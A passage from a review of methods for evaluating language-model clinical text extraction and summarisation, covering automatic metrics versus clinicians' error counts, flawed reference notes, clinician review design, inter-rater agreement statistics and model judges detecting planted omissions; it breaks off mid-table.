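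Many of the harmless pairs had less surrounding text, as in the negation test, so the table exaggerates how badly word-based scores rank the two kinds of change. But reports with a dangerous mistake averaged 97 on BERTScore and 88 on ROUGE-L.

A second test used four reports, each rewritten at five levels of severity. All the scores fell from the first level (changes of style) to the second (trivial factual errors), then rose at the third (a single dangerous error). They fell again at the fourth (several dangerous errors) and rose at the fifth and most severe, where the report contradicted itself. For example, one report said that staff had removed a catheter and later described the same catheter as badly placed.

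Li and colleagues attribute both rises to the amount of text that changed. The trivial errors involved more rewording than the single dangerous one, and a contradiction can be just one added sentence. Four reports per level is a very small sample, but all the scores followed this pattern.

### Scores and radiologists' error counts

In *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote reports on 208 chest X-ray studies, and radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in all 624 reports. Xu and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau between each automatic score and the error counts.

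| Score | Tau with significant errors | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | Right direction |
| SRR-BERT | −0.133 | Right direction |
| RadCliQ | −0.107 | Right direction |
| ROUGE | −0.038 | Could be chance |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | Could be chance |
| RadGraph | −0.011 | Could be chance |
| BLEU | +0.034 | Could be chance |
| CheXbert | +0.074 | Wrong direction |

SRR-BERT is similar to CheXbert but has 55 labels instead of 14. RadCliQ combines several of the other scores.

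Even the strongest of these relationships is weak. If two of the reports were picked at random, the one with the higher GREEN score would have fewer significant errors about 59% of the time, or slightly more, ignoring ties. With CheXbert the figure would be about 46%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

CheXbert did well on one type of error, though, which was omitted findings. Among reports on the same X-ray, its tau with omissions was −0.503, almost as strong as SRR-BERT's −0.512. Longer reports may mention more of the 14 conditions, which prevents omissions but leaves more room for other mistakes. No score was clearly related to the radiologists' counts of false findings, wrong locations or wrong severity.

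Agreement also depends on which reports are compared. When Xu and colleagues compared only the three reports on the same X-ray, tau improved from −0.027 to −0.160 for BERTScore and from +0.034 to −0.153 for BLEU. Neither new figure is likely to be due to chance. Comparing a report on a healthy chest with one on a complicated case probably hides a relation between scores and clinicians' judgements that exists among reports on the same X-ray.

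GREEN was ahead in both comparisons. However, two of *RadEval*'s authors helped to create GREEN and SRR-BERT, and in *ReEvalMed* GREEN barely distinguished dangerous changes from harmless ones. A test by an independent team would be useful.

Weak correlations may also arise partly because radiologists disagree with one another. Li and colleagues looked at an older dataset in which six radiologists had counted errors in the same reports. For significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. For insignificant errors, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.32.

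This disagreement limits how closely any score can match a radiologist's counts. If two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.4 and their mistakes are independent, even a perfect score would correlate with one radiologist's counts at only √0.4, or about 0.63. Averaging six radiologists' counts would raise the limit to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.5 with a single reviewer is therefore better than it looks. But independent mistakes only pull correlations towards zero, so they don't explain why CheXbert's correlations had the wrong sign.

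### Facts the model never saw

A reference answer can also contain facts that were not in the model's source. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient should stop the antibiotic on Friday and see a cardiologist in two weeks, and first records both decisions in the discharge summary. A model given only the earlier notes could match these statements only by guessing.

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 200 discharge summaries written by doctors into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8% of them. Even a system that captured every supported fact would therefore reproduce less than a fifth of the facts in the doctors' summaries.

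The team then had models summarise the same notes. For each patient, they measured how much the model's summary overlapped with the doctor's, separately for supported and unsupported facts. The table shows the correlation (Spearman's rho) between two common scores and each kind of overlap.

| Score and model | Overlap on supported facts | Overlap on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.49 |
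| BLEU, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU, Med42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

A higher ROUGE-L was therefore a poor sign that a model had summarised the notes well, and a better sign that it had reproduced things the notes didn't contain. Two more models, Gemma and MedGemma, showed the same pattern.

Length may explain part of this. The doctors' summaries averaged 168 facts, and Llama's averaged 52. When a doctor's summary is short, it is closer in length to Llama's, which tends to raise ROUGE-L. It also has fewer unsupported facts for Llama to leave out, which raises the overlap on unsupported facts.

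Clinicians didn't rate these summaries, so the study shows what affects ROUGE-L scores rather than what doctors prefer. A language model judged all the facts. Five clinicians checked a small sample and agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about support and 19 of 20 about matching. An "unsupported" fact isn't necessarily wrong. The models received clinical notes but not the hospital's separate laboratory results or medication orders, which could account for many of the missing facts.

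This problem should be small for an extraction from a single note if the reference answer comes from the same note. It is more likely when the reference comes from a registry or a later document.

### Evidence in favour of the scores

Some studies have found a stronger relation between automatic scores and clinicians' judgements. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes reports on three-dimensional X-rays of the teeth and jaws. The researchers compared its reports with those of novice, intermediate and senior radiologists, and calculated Spearman correlations between BLEU or ROUGE-L scores and the experts' assessments.

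| Experts' assessment | Correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Dental clinicians' preference ranking | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Dental clinicians' quality scores | −0.43 to −0.50 |
| Radiologists' preference ranking | −0.34 to −0.39 |
| Omissions counted by radiologists | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Incorrect statements counted by radiologists | −0.32 to −0.36 |

These correlations are all negative, which is the right direction because low numbers were good on every assessment. They are much stronger than the correlations in *RadEval*, even allowing for the different type of coefficient. In their results, Wu and colleagues call the scores useful proxies for preference and completeness, but in their discussion they call the relation with clinicians' ratings relatively weak. Both descriptions are fair, because a correlation of about −0.5 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

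Much of the correlation between automatic scores and clinicians' ratings may come from differences between the groups of writers. Senior radiologists' reports had the highest average BLEU (0.36) and the best ratings, and novices' reports had the lowest BLEU (0.07). If the correlations cover all the writers together, as seems likely, a score could correlate well with the ratings just by separating seniors' reports from novices'.

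The scores were less reliable for ranking the model against the radiologists. Its BLEU of 0.30 was higher than the intermediate radiologists' 0.23, but radiologists rated its reports worse for clinical use (2.91 against 2.42, where lower is better). The handoff study found the same reversal, and Wu and colleagues suggest a similar cause, which is that the model's template-like phrasing resembled the reference reports but didn't always get the details of each lesion right.

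Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, also found moderate correlations in a pilot study from Moscow. Six models summarised 30 patients' records for a radiologist, and experts rated all 180 summaries. Clinicians had written reference summaries for comparison.

| Experts' rating | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
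|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Completeness | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Redundancy | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.19 |

BERTScore allows for synonyms, which probably explains its lead on relevance and completeness. Its correlation with the experts' judgements was weakest on hallucinations, at 0.23. The experts marked these only as present or absent, which by itself keeps the correlation below about 0.8, but the actual figure is much lower.

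BERTScore also followed the experts more closely than a second language model acting as a judge. The difference was clear for coherence (0.41 against 0.22), but small for relevance (0.61 against 0.59) and hallucinations (0.23 against 0.22). These figures come from a separate analysis, so they differ slightly from those in the table. The judges were small models that could run on two graphics cards, so the result is weak evidence of how BERTScore would compare with the best judges available now.

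Vasilev and colleagues' ratings appear to be the same as Borisov and colleagues', but the two papers attach them to different models. Borisov and colleagues reported completeness scores of 3.93 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.57 for Qwen3-32B. In Vasilev and colleagues' table, the matching rows are labelled Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, and Llama-3.2-3B comes last with 2.3. The rows must be mislabelled in at least one of the papers, so the surprising finding that the 3B model scored higher than a model ten times its size may be a mistake. The labels don't affect the correlations or the gap between grammar and completeness scores.

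### When the reference answer is wrong

Automatic scores are calculated as if the reference answers were right. In the myeloma and Finnish studies, specialists who re-examined mismatches found that some of the model's "errors" were correct answers. Other researchers have measured how often reference data are wrong.

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to extract up to 61 values per patient from German notes on prostate cancer. Study nurses and physicians had already entered the same values in a research database by hand. A medical physicist checked the entries for ten test patients, and about 7.5% needed correcting. Most of the corrections were to the dates of diagnosis or of the first ECOG score, which rates how well a patient copes with daily life.

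Among the 90 patients used to develop the instructions, the model gave a date for the first ECOG score in 24 cases where the database had none. The automatic comparison counted all 24 as mismatches. The team then checked the notes and, in 23 of the 24 cases, found a date that staff had not entered. But the model gave the right date in only 14 cases, so assuming it was right whenever the database had no date would have been wrong in ten.

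Mistakes in the reference can also give the worse of two models the higher score. Suppose 75 of the 1,000 values in a reference database are wrong. Model A extracts every value correctly and scores 92.5%. Model B was trained on the same database, so it repeats 60 of the 75 mistakes, and it gets 20 other values wrong. It scores 96.5%, although only 92% of its values are right.

Random mistakes in the reference answers do less damage than consistent ones. A model is unlikely to repeat them, so they lower every model's score by a similar amount and usually don't change the ranking. Scores are most misleading when a model has learned the habits of the people who made the reference answers, because it can repeat their mistakes and be marked correct.

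References that clinicians write specifically for research have problems too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, two public collections that developers use to test note-drafting software.

| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes examined | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

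The audit rated 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in PriMock57 as critical. Missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030. Others were errors or statements that had become too certain. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

These figures call for caution because language models did the auditing. The models were told to accept valid paraphrases, but they judged each note by whether it kept the facts established in the transcript, and a good short note leaves some of those out. Two models rating the importance of the same details also agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18) until the team wrote detailed rules.

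Models can also misread these transcripts. PriMock57 contains garbled speech, and when Fox and colleagues first had a model list the facts in each consultation, 19 of the 57 lists had serious faults that one round of correction didn't fix. In some, the model had turned unclear speech into a confident statement. The team later improved its method. Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation tools, acknowledge that no independent clinicians have confirmed that the omissions they identify are real documentation failures.

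The claim that every note is flawed may therefore be too strong, but the broader point probably holds. Even if clinicians rejected three-quarters of the discrepancies, the average PriMock57 note would still have between two and three, and the average ACI-Bench note nearly two. A model that recorded those facts correctly would score lower for doing so.

### When a cheap score is good enough

Automatic scores work best for regression testing, which means rerunning the same test after every change to a system to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose a team rewrites its instructions to a model, and the number of correct yes-or-no answers on a fixed set of 1,000 falls from 950 to 900. That drop is too large to be chance. Mistakes in the reference answers hardly matter, because they affect both versions about equally. A clinician can then read only the 50 or more answers that changed from right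 to wrong, instead of all 1,000.

*RadEval* gives some support for this use, because BLEU and BERTScore tended to fall as errors increased among reports on the same X-ray. A tau of −0.16 is far too weak to choose between two individual reports, but small differences can add up to a reliable signal over hundreds of records.

The signal is reliable only if the style of the output stays the same. If the team switches to a new model that writes "pyrexia" instead of "fever", the score may fall although nothing has gone wrong. In the handoff study, a consistent difference in style made the scores rank the notes in the wrong order, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. A stable score doesn't prove safety either, since a new version could replace ten harmless errors with ten dangerous ones.

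Closed fields, which allow only a few permitted answers or one exact value, largely avoid the problem of style. Nachbar and colleagues' model matched the database on 98% of planned treatment start dates, and that figure is a roughly fair measure of its accuracy. The model also matched on 100% of entries for the study site and the tumour site, but every patient attended the same hospital and had prostate cancer, so a program that gave the same answer every time would also have scored 100%. Before trusting a high score on a closed field, a team should check what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.

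Even in closed fields, ROUGE, BERTScore and exact match need a reference answer that someone has prepared. A new patient's record has none, so these scores can't check the extraction a doctor is about to use.

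## How should a clinician review be designed, and how far do reviewers agree?

A clinician can review an extraction without a reference answer, but the result then depends on the reviewer and the instructions they follow. Schwethelm and colleagues describe in unusual detail how three doctors made the 13,744 item-level judgements on MIMIC-Note-Extract.

### Deciding what the extraction is for

The design of a clinician review should start with how the extractions will be used, because that determines which errors matter most. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) extracted diagnoses of substance use disorder from 919,783 notes to supplement the diagnosis codes already in patients' records. A missed diagnosis left the existing codes unchanged, but an invented one could give a patient a false label.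 The team therefore chose strict filters, preferring to lose a true diagnosis rather than admit a false one. For a list of drug allergies, most doctors would rather admit a false entry than lose a true one.

McKinney and colleagues recommend fixing the endpoints in a written protocol before the review starts. Otherwise a team that finds 95% accuracy by item and 73% by case can decide afterwards which to call "accuracy". The system should also stop changing. Schwethelm and colleagues froze theirs before the final validation and didn't correct the extractions the doctors reviewed, so the sample remained representative of the rest.

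### Choosing the records

A team that picks clear, typical records will overestimate accuracy. McKinney and colleagues suggest selecting consecutive cases, which include the unclear ones that doctors see in practice, and reporting results separately by age group, sex, race and ethnicity.

Consecutive cases include few rare or complex patients, so a team may need to review extra ones and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 5% of a hospital's records are complex. Reviewers check 100 ordinary records, of which 96 have no errors, and 100 complex ones, of which 70 have no errors. Pooling all 200 records gives an error-free rate of 83%. Weighting each group by its share of the hospital's records gives 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 70%, or 94.7%. The team should report both this figure and the 70% for complex records.

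Mahbub and colleagues sent their expert only high-uncertainty cases, in which the model had found a diagnosis that was missing from the patient's codes. This is an efficient way to find false diagnoses, but it can't give an overall error rate or find diagnoses that the model missed.

The doctors' review in MIMIC-Note-Extract covered only the extractions made by a language model. Schwethelm and colleagues used fixed rules where the text was simple, and they excluded those extractions from the review because anyone can inspect a rule. For allergies, the rules handled 99.1% of cases. The doctors judged an average of 6.7 allergy items per review, whereas admissions with any recorded allergy average 3.6 in the full dataset, so they were probably looking mainly at the long or unusual lists left to the model. If so, the reported 99.8% accuracy applies to less than 1% of the allergy data. The rest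 may well be just as accurate, but a faulty rule repeats its mistake every time, and a small sample of rule-based cases would have taken little effort to check.

### How many records?

Schwethelm and colleagues used a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected accuracy, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They expected 80% accuracy and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, so n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.06² = 170.7, which they rounded up to 171 cases for each section of the discharge summary.

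| Expected accuracy | Margin of error | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 points | 267 |
| 80% | 6 points | 171 |
| 95% | 6 points | 51 |
| 80% | 3 points | 683 |
| 95% | 1 point | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error requires reviewing about four times as many cases. The assumption that 80% of cases would be free of errors was cautious for most sections, but not for past medical history, where only 72.8% were. The margin of error for that figure was 6.4 percentage points, slightly wider than planned.

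The sample size in the formula is the number of cases, not the number of items. Errors cluster within records, so a team learns less from 12 items in one record than from 12 items in 12 records. Schwethelm and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole cases, which gave a margin of error of 1.5 points for the item-level result on past medical history. Treating every judgement as independent would have given a margin of about 0.8 points, making the result look about twice as precise as it was.

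A sample of 171 is also too small to find rare errors. An error that affects one record in 1,000 would affect about 300 of the 300,720 discharge summaries, but the sample would have only a 16% chance of including one of them. If the doctors find no errors of a particular kind in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, or more than 5,000 summaries.

### Access to the source, and blinding

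In the study by Schwethelm and colleagues, doctors had the source text beside the extraction. Without the source, reviewers can judge only how a text reads. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* had five raters assess 125 reports on spine scans, some written by a model and some by radiologists. The raters saw neither the scans nor a list of findings, so they could judge whether a report was clear but not whether it had missed a slipped disc.

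Those raters also didn't know who had written each report. Blinding matters whenever a study compares systems with each other or with people, because reviewers may already have opinions about AI. It is practical even in large comparisons. According to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*, blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI products and 18 human note takers.

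Blinding can fail if each model has a recognisable style. *Assessing the clinical applicability of large language models for microwave ablation guidance* did not attempt it, on the grounds that experts would recognise each model's formatting and stock phrases, but did convert every answer to plain text. Extractions should be easier to blind, since every system fills in the same fields. A team can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each extraction at the end of the review.

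When a team reviews only one system, it has no second system whose identity it could hide from reviewers, but it can test how well they catch errors by mixing in some extractions with planted errors. If reviewers find only 40 of 50 planted omissions, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, although real omissions may be harder or easier to spot.

### A second, independent reviewer

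For each section, 121 of the 171 cases had one doctor as reviewer, and the other 50 had two, who worked independently. That makes 221 reviews per section, or about 74 per doctor. Reviewing every case twice would have taken 342.

A second reviewer also helps to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one doctor finds 20 omissions, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second doctor caught half of the first doctor's 20, so probably catches about half of all omissions. If the second doctor's 15 is half of the total, there are about 30 omissions, 5 more than the two doctors found together. The true total is likely to be higher, because an omission that one doctor misses is often hard for the other to find too.

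Reviewers' standards can also drift during a long task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations. After every 30, the team calculated the raters' agreement and gave them feedback. The same routine would suit a large extraction review.

Agreement figures can leave out disagreements about what is relevant. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, pairs of clinicians answered questions about ten reports and agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both answered. For another 139 questions, only one of the two thought the report contained anything relevant. Counting those as disagreements would lower agreement to about 70%. Although the clinicians all had the same multipage instructions, they disagreed more often about which facts warranted an answer than about what the facts were.

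### Kappa and AC1

Schwethelm and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which they preferred to raw agreement because nearly all the extractions were correct. AC1 and Cohen's kappa have the same basic formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. With two possible labels, "right" and "wrong", the calculations are:

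- **Kappa:** multiply the two reviewers' shares of "right", multiply their shares of "wrong", and add the results.
- **AC1:** multiply the average share of "right" by the average share of "wrong", and double it.

In each row below, two doctors check 100 fields and disagree on six. Each doctor marks an error in three fields where the other does not.

| Both say "right" | Both say "wrong" | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
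|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 92 | 2 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 94 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

In the last row, each doctor approves 97% of the fields. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 94%. The doctors' actual agreement is also about 94%, so kappa is roughly zero. For AC1, the agreement expected by chance is only 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 6%, so AC1 stays high.

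Researchers often choose AC1 for this reason, and it does avoid the odd result that reviewers look less reliable when the extraction system improves. But the near-zero kappa in the last row reflects a real disagreement, since the two doctors found three errors each and had none in common. AC1 is a reasonable guide to whether two reviewers would approve the same fields, but a poor guide to whether they would find the same errors.

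This may be a problem in MIMIC-Note-Extract. For past medical history, the doctors agreed on 90.4% of items and AC1 was 90.1%, so the correction for chance changed almost nothing. Over the whole sample, they marked 5.1% of the history items as errors. Two reviewers who each mark 5.1% can disagree on at most 10.2% of items, and these doctors disagreed on 9.6%. If the 50 double-reviewed cases were typical, the doctors hardly ever marked the same error in the same way, and kappa would be close to zero. Those cases may have contained more errors than average, which would make kappa higher. Publishing the number of errors that both doctors marked would settle the question.

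### Rating scales with defined levels

Marking an item right or wrong is simpler than rating a whole extraction from 1 to 5, where one doctor's 3 may be another's 4. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, deals with this by describing what each number means. For accuracy, the levels are roughly these:

| Rating | Accuracy of the summary |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement can be traced to the notes |
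| 4 | A statement has the wrong source or timing but is still factually right |
| 3 | A statement comes from the notes but has the wrong context |
| 2 | One major error, with a clear falsification or fabrication |
| 1 | Several major errors of this kind |

Suppose an extraction has 20 correct entries and one invented penicillin allergy. On a scale without defined levels, one doctor might give it a 4 because nearly everything is right, while another might give it a 1 because the error could do harm. With the defined levels, both should give it a 2. Readers can also tell what that 2 means, whereas the 4s and 5s that physicians gave for five cases in CaseReportBench are much harder to interpret.

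*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes how a panel of nine people built the form, including three physicians, two software developers and a quality improvement specialist. They worked in three rounds:

1. They reviewed earlier research and took an existing form for notes written by clinicians as their starting point. They dropped two of its qualities, "up-to-date" and "consistent", which they thought other items covered, and added citations and stigmatising language.
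2. They wrote definitions and scoring instructions.
3. Three senior physicians from different specialties tried the form, and the panel revised it until all three accepted the wording.

To test the form, the team sampled 200 patients from 11 specialties in fixed proportions. They calculated that five raters would each need to complete at least 84 evaluations. Five junior and two senior physicians trained on three worked examples, practised, and then had to show agreement on three more cases before starting the evaluations.

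The team reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867 for the average of five raters' scores. An ICC measures the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between summaries rather than from differences between raters. The reliability of a single rater is ICC ÷ (5 − 4 × ICC), or 0.57. This is almost the same as the study's Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance.

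| Quality | ICC, average of five raters | One rater, calculated | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

A hospital that asks one doctor to fill in the form should therefore expect reliability of about 0.57. It may get less if it is choosing between two good products, because raters agree more easily when some summaries are terrible, and the study included summaries with deliberate mistakes. Those summaries also made it easy to test whether the form could separate good summaries from bad ones. The test compared GPT-4o summaries written to be as good as possible with summaries from weaker models that had been instructed to include errors.

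A third figure, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.879. It measures whether the form's different ratings rise and fall together, not whether two doctors agree.

The study didn't compare the defined levels with a scale that had no definitions, so it can't show how much the definitions help. Agreement was best on citations and brevity, where a rater can largely count faults. It was much lower on thoroughness, where a doctor has to decide which omissions are pertinent before counting them. The thoroughness scale also has a gap, since a summary with one pertinent omission and one potentially pertinent one fits neither the 3 nor the 2.

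Few teams design their reviews this carefully. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, most of them about models' answers to health questions. Only two relied solely on a validated instrument, and 47 had five or fewer evaluators. What one study called "usefulness", another could call "relevance", "completeness" or "clarity", and five studies didn't define what they were rating.

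### Disagreements that are worth keeping

When two reviewers disagree because one misread a dose, a short discussion or a third reviewer will settle it. But many disagreements are about judgement, and forcing a consensus hides them. The radiologists in the microwave ablation study discussed their disagreements and then scored again. A team that does this should keep the original scores, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how an ordinary doctor would judge the output alone.

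Agreement varies widely from one question to another. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, pairs of annotators answered questions about reports of clinical trials. Their agreement (AC1) averaged 0.78, but it was 1.00 on whether a report gave the location of the protocol and only 0.33 on whether the researchers had planned certain analyses in advance. Deschepper and colleagues similarly found that clinicians reviewing discharge letters agreed well on an overall score but less on the individual questions behind it.

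*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the largest study of physicians' disagreements, suggests that a few unusually strict or lenient doctors are not the main cause. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Only part of the remaining 81.8% reflects physicians reacting differently to the same answer, because it also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

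Their most useful finding for review design is that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty. Questions on which medicine has no clear answer produced no more disagreement than usual. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, so better instructions would help but wouldn't remove most disagreement. When clinicians review an extraction, the context they lack is usually what the reader needs it for. A reviewer who knows that an anaesthetist will use the extraction tomorrow morning has less to guess than one who is asked only whether it is "useful".

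Specialty and role could still matter more for extractions than for chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded. In Borisov and colleagues' study, radiologists wanted different facts depending on which patients they saw, and in Han's, parents and cardiologists rated the same summaries differently. Yang and colleagues criticise studies that asked clinicians, rather than patients, whether patients would understand a text.

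Averaging ratings hides such differences. Suppose two emergency doctors give an extraction a 5 because it has everything they need for immediate care, and two family doctors give it a 1 because it omits the follow-up plan. The average is 3, the same as for an extraction that all four find mediocre. The first extraction needs a field for the follow-up plan, or a separate version for family doctors, while the second needs general improvement. Reporting the ratings by role would distinguish the two cases.

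### Error categories

Schwethelm and colleagues' doctors labelled each item as approved, ambiguous or one of five kinds of error.

| Category | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 231 | The medication list left out the patient's insulin |
| Wrong attribute | 157 | A single dose of furosemide became one dose a day, with no end date |
| Altered meaning | 42 | The model took the 1,250 mg in a calcium tablet's description as the dose |
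| Fabrication | 14 | "Stents" became "coronary artery stents" |
| Wrong boundaries | 10 | A passage ended two lines early and lost a suspected bowel obstruction |
| Ambiguous | 992 | The note said "40-80 mg", and the model recorded a dose of 80 mg |

Omissions made up half of the 454 errors, and nearly three-quarters of them were in the physical examination and past medical history. The total counts an error twice if two doctors marked it.

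The categories describe how an extraction went wrong, but not how much harm it could do. Schwethelm and colleagues call fabrications and altered meanings "critical failures" and note that they are rare. But recording a single dose of furosemide, a strong diuretic, as a daily one counts as a wrong attribute, even though a patient who took it every day could become dangerously dehydrated. The guess about stents is fairly harmless but counts as a fabrication. A review for clinical use therefore needs a separate severity grade.

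Schwethelm and colleagues left the 992 ambiguous judgements, more than twice the total number of errors, out of their accuracy figures. The two medication lists accounted for 939 of these judgements. The next table uses the published counts to compare three ways of treating ambiguous judgements.

| Treatment of ambiguous items | Discharge medications | Medications on admission |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 97.4% | 99.0% |
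| Counted as correct | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Counted as wrong | 73.9% | 80.2% |

The first row differs slightly from the published 97.2% and 99.3%, because Schwethelm and colleagues averaged the judgements within each case first.

It would be unfair to count ambiguous items as model errors, since the problem was usually an incomplete dose in the note. One doctor routinely marked such items as ambiguous, while the others approved them. The published agreement figures don't show this difference because they combine "approved" and "ambiguous" into one label. It is best to report the share of ambiguous items next to the accuracy figure. Clearer instructions on incomplete doses would also have made the three doctors' labels easier to compare.

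### Results by item and by patient

A review should report results separately for each field, both by item and by case. MIMIC-Note-Extract counted two doctors as agreeing on a case (one section of a patient's summary) only if they gave every item in it the same label.

| Section | Accuracy by item | Accuracy by case | Agreement by item | Agreement by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% | 90.4% | 56% |
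| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% | 90.9% | 68% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% | 97.1% | 76% |
| Pertinent results | 92.2% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 80% |
| Allergies | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98% |

The ranking depends on whether accuracy is measured by item or by case. Pertinent results, such as scan findings, have the lowest accuracy by item but higher accuracy by case than past medical history, because each case contains far fewer pertinent results than history items.

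Agreement is also much lower on whole cases than on single items. Two doctors labelled the whole past medical history identically in only 28 of 50 cases. In some of the other 22, both doctors may have found an error but not the same one. Even so, the 72.8% depends heavily on which doctor did the checking. Schwethelm and colleagues counted a case as half correct when one doctor passed it and the other didn't. That is a sensible way to estimate an average, but a doctor using that patient's history needs to know which entry was in dispute.

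### Reporting guidance

Several recent checklists set out what researchers should report. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, cover many kinds of study and task in 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Researchers filling in the accompanying checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, are expected to explain the healthcare context and the use case, which is the right place to say who will read the extraction and why. An international group published *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* in February 2026. The CHART statement, in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), applies to chatbots that give health advice, so it fits extraction poorly.

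*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* recommends defining every option on a rating scale. It also found that studies rarely reported whether evaluators had received adequate training.

A checklist can make researchers disclose a weak design, but it can't fix the design. Teams would help more by publishing every reviewer's label for every item, where privacy rules allow. Readers could then calculate kappa as well as AC1, handle ambiguous items to suit their own purposes, and see whether two doctors found the same errors.

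## Can a second model or the signing clinician catch the remaining errors?

Reviewing a few hundred extractions gives an estimate of how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't correct the extraction that a doctor is about to use. A second language model, called a model judge, might catch errors in that extraction by comparing it with the source, and the clinician who signs the record might catch them by reading it before signing. Both miss many errors, and model judges are especially likely to miss omissions unless they work from a list of facts.

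### How well judges notice omissions

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark of 500 pairs of consultation notes. The two notes in each pair are the same except for one planted error. Many of the clinicians' existing notes couldn't serve as the error-free versions, because the team's audit had found discrepancies in all of them. The team therefore built the pairs in steps:

1. A model listed the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list.
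2. Models corrected the note until it contained the listed facts.
3. Models made copies with one change each. In 298 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added a false statement or altered a true one.
4. Models from two different families checked most of the omissions. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed, often because the note mentioned the fact again somewhere else.

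The main score, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half. If a judge rates the flawed note lower in 20 of 100 pairs, higher in 10 and the same in 70, it scores 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, compared with an expected 0.50 for random guessing.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs. They varied whether the judge looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether they ran it once or eight times. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

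A hospital has only one version of each note, so it also needs to know how often a judge flags a note with an omission (detection) and how often it flags an intact one (false alarms). The table gives four of the eight designs.

| What the judge looks for | Answer | Added or altered content | Omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
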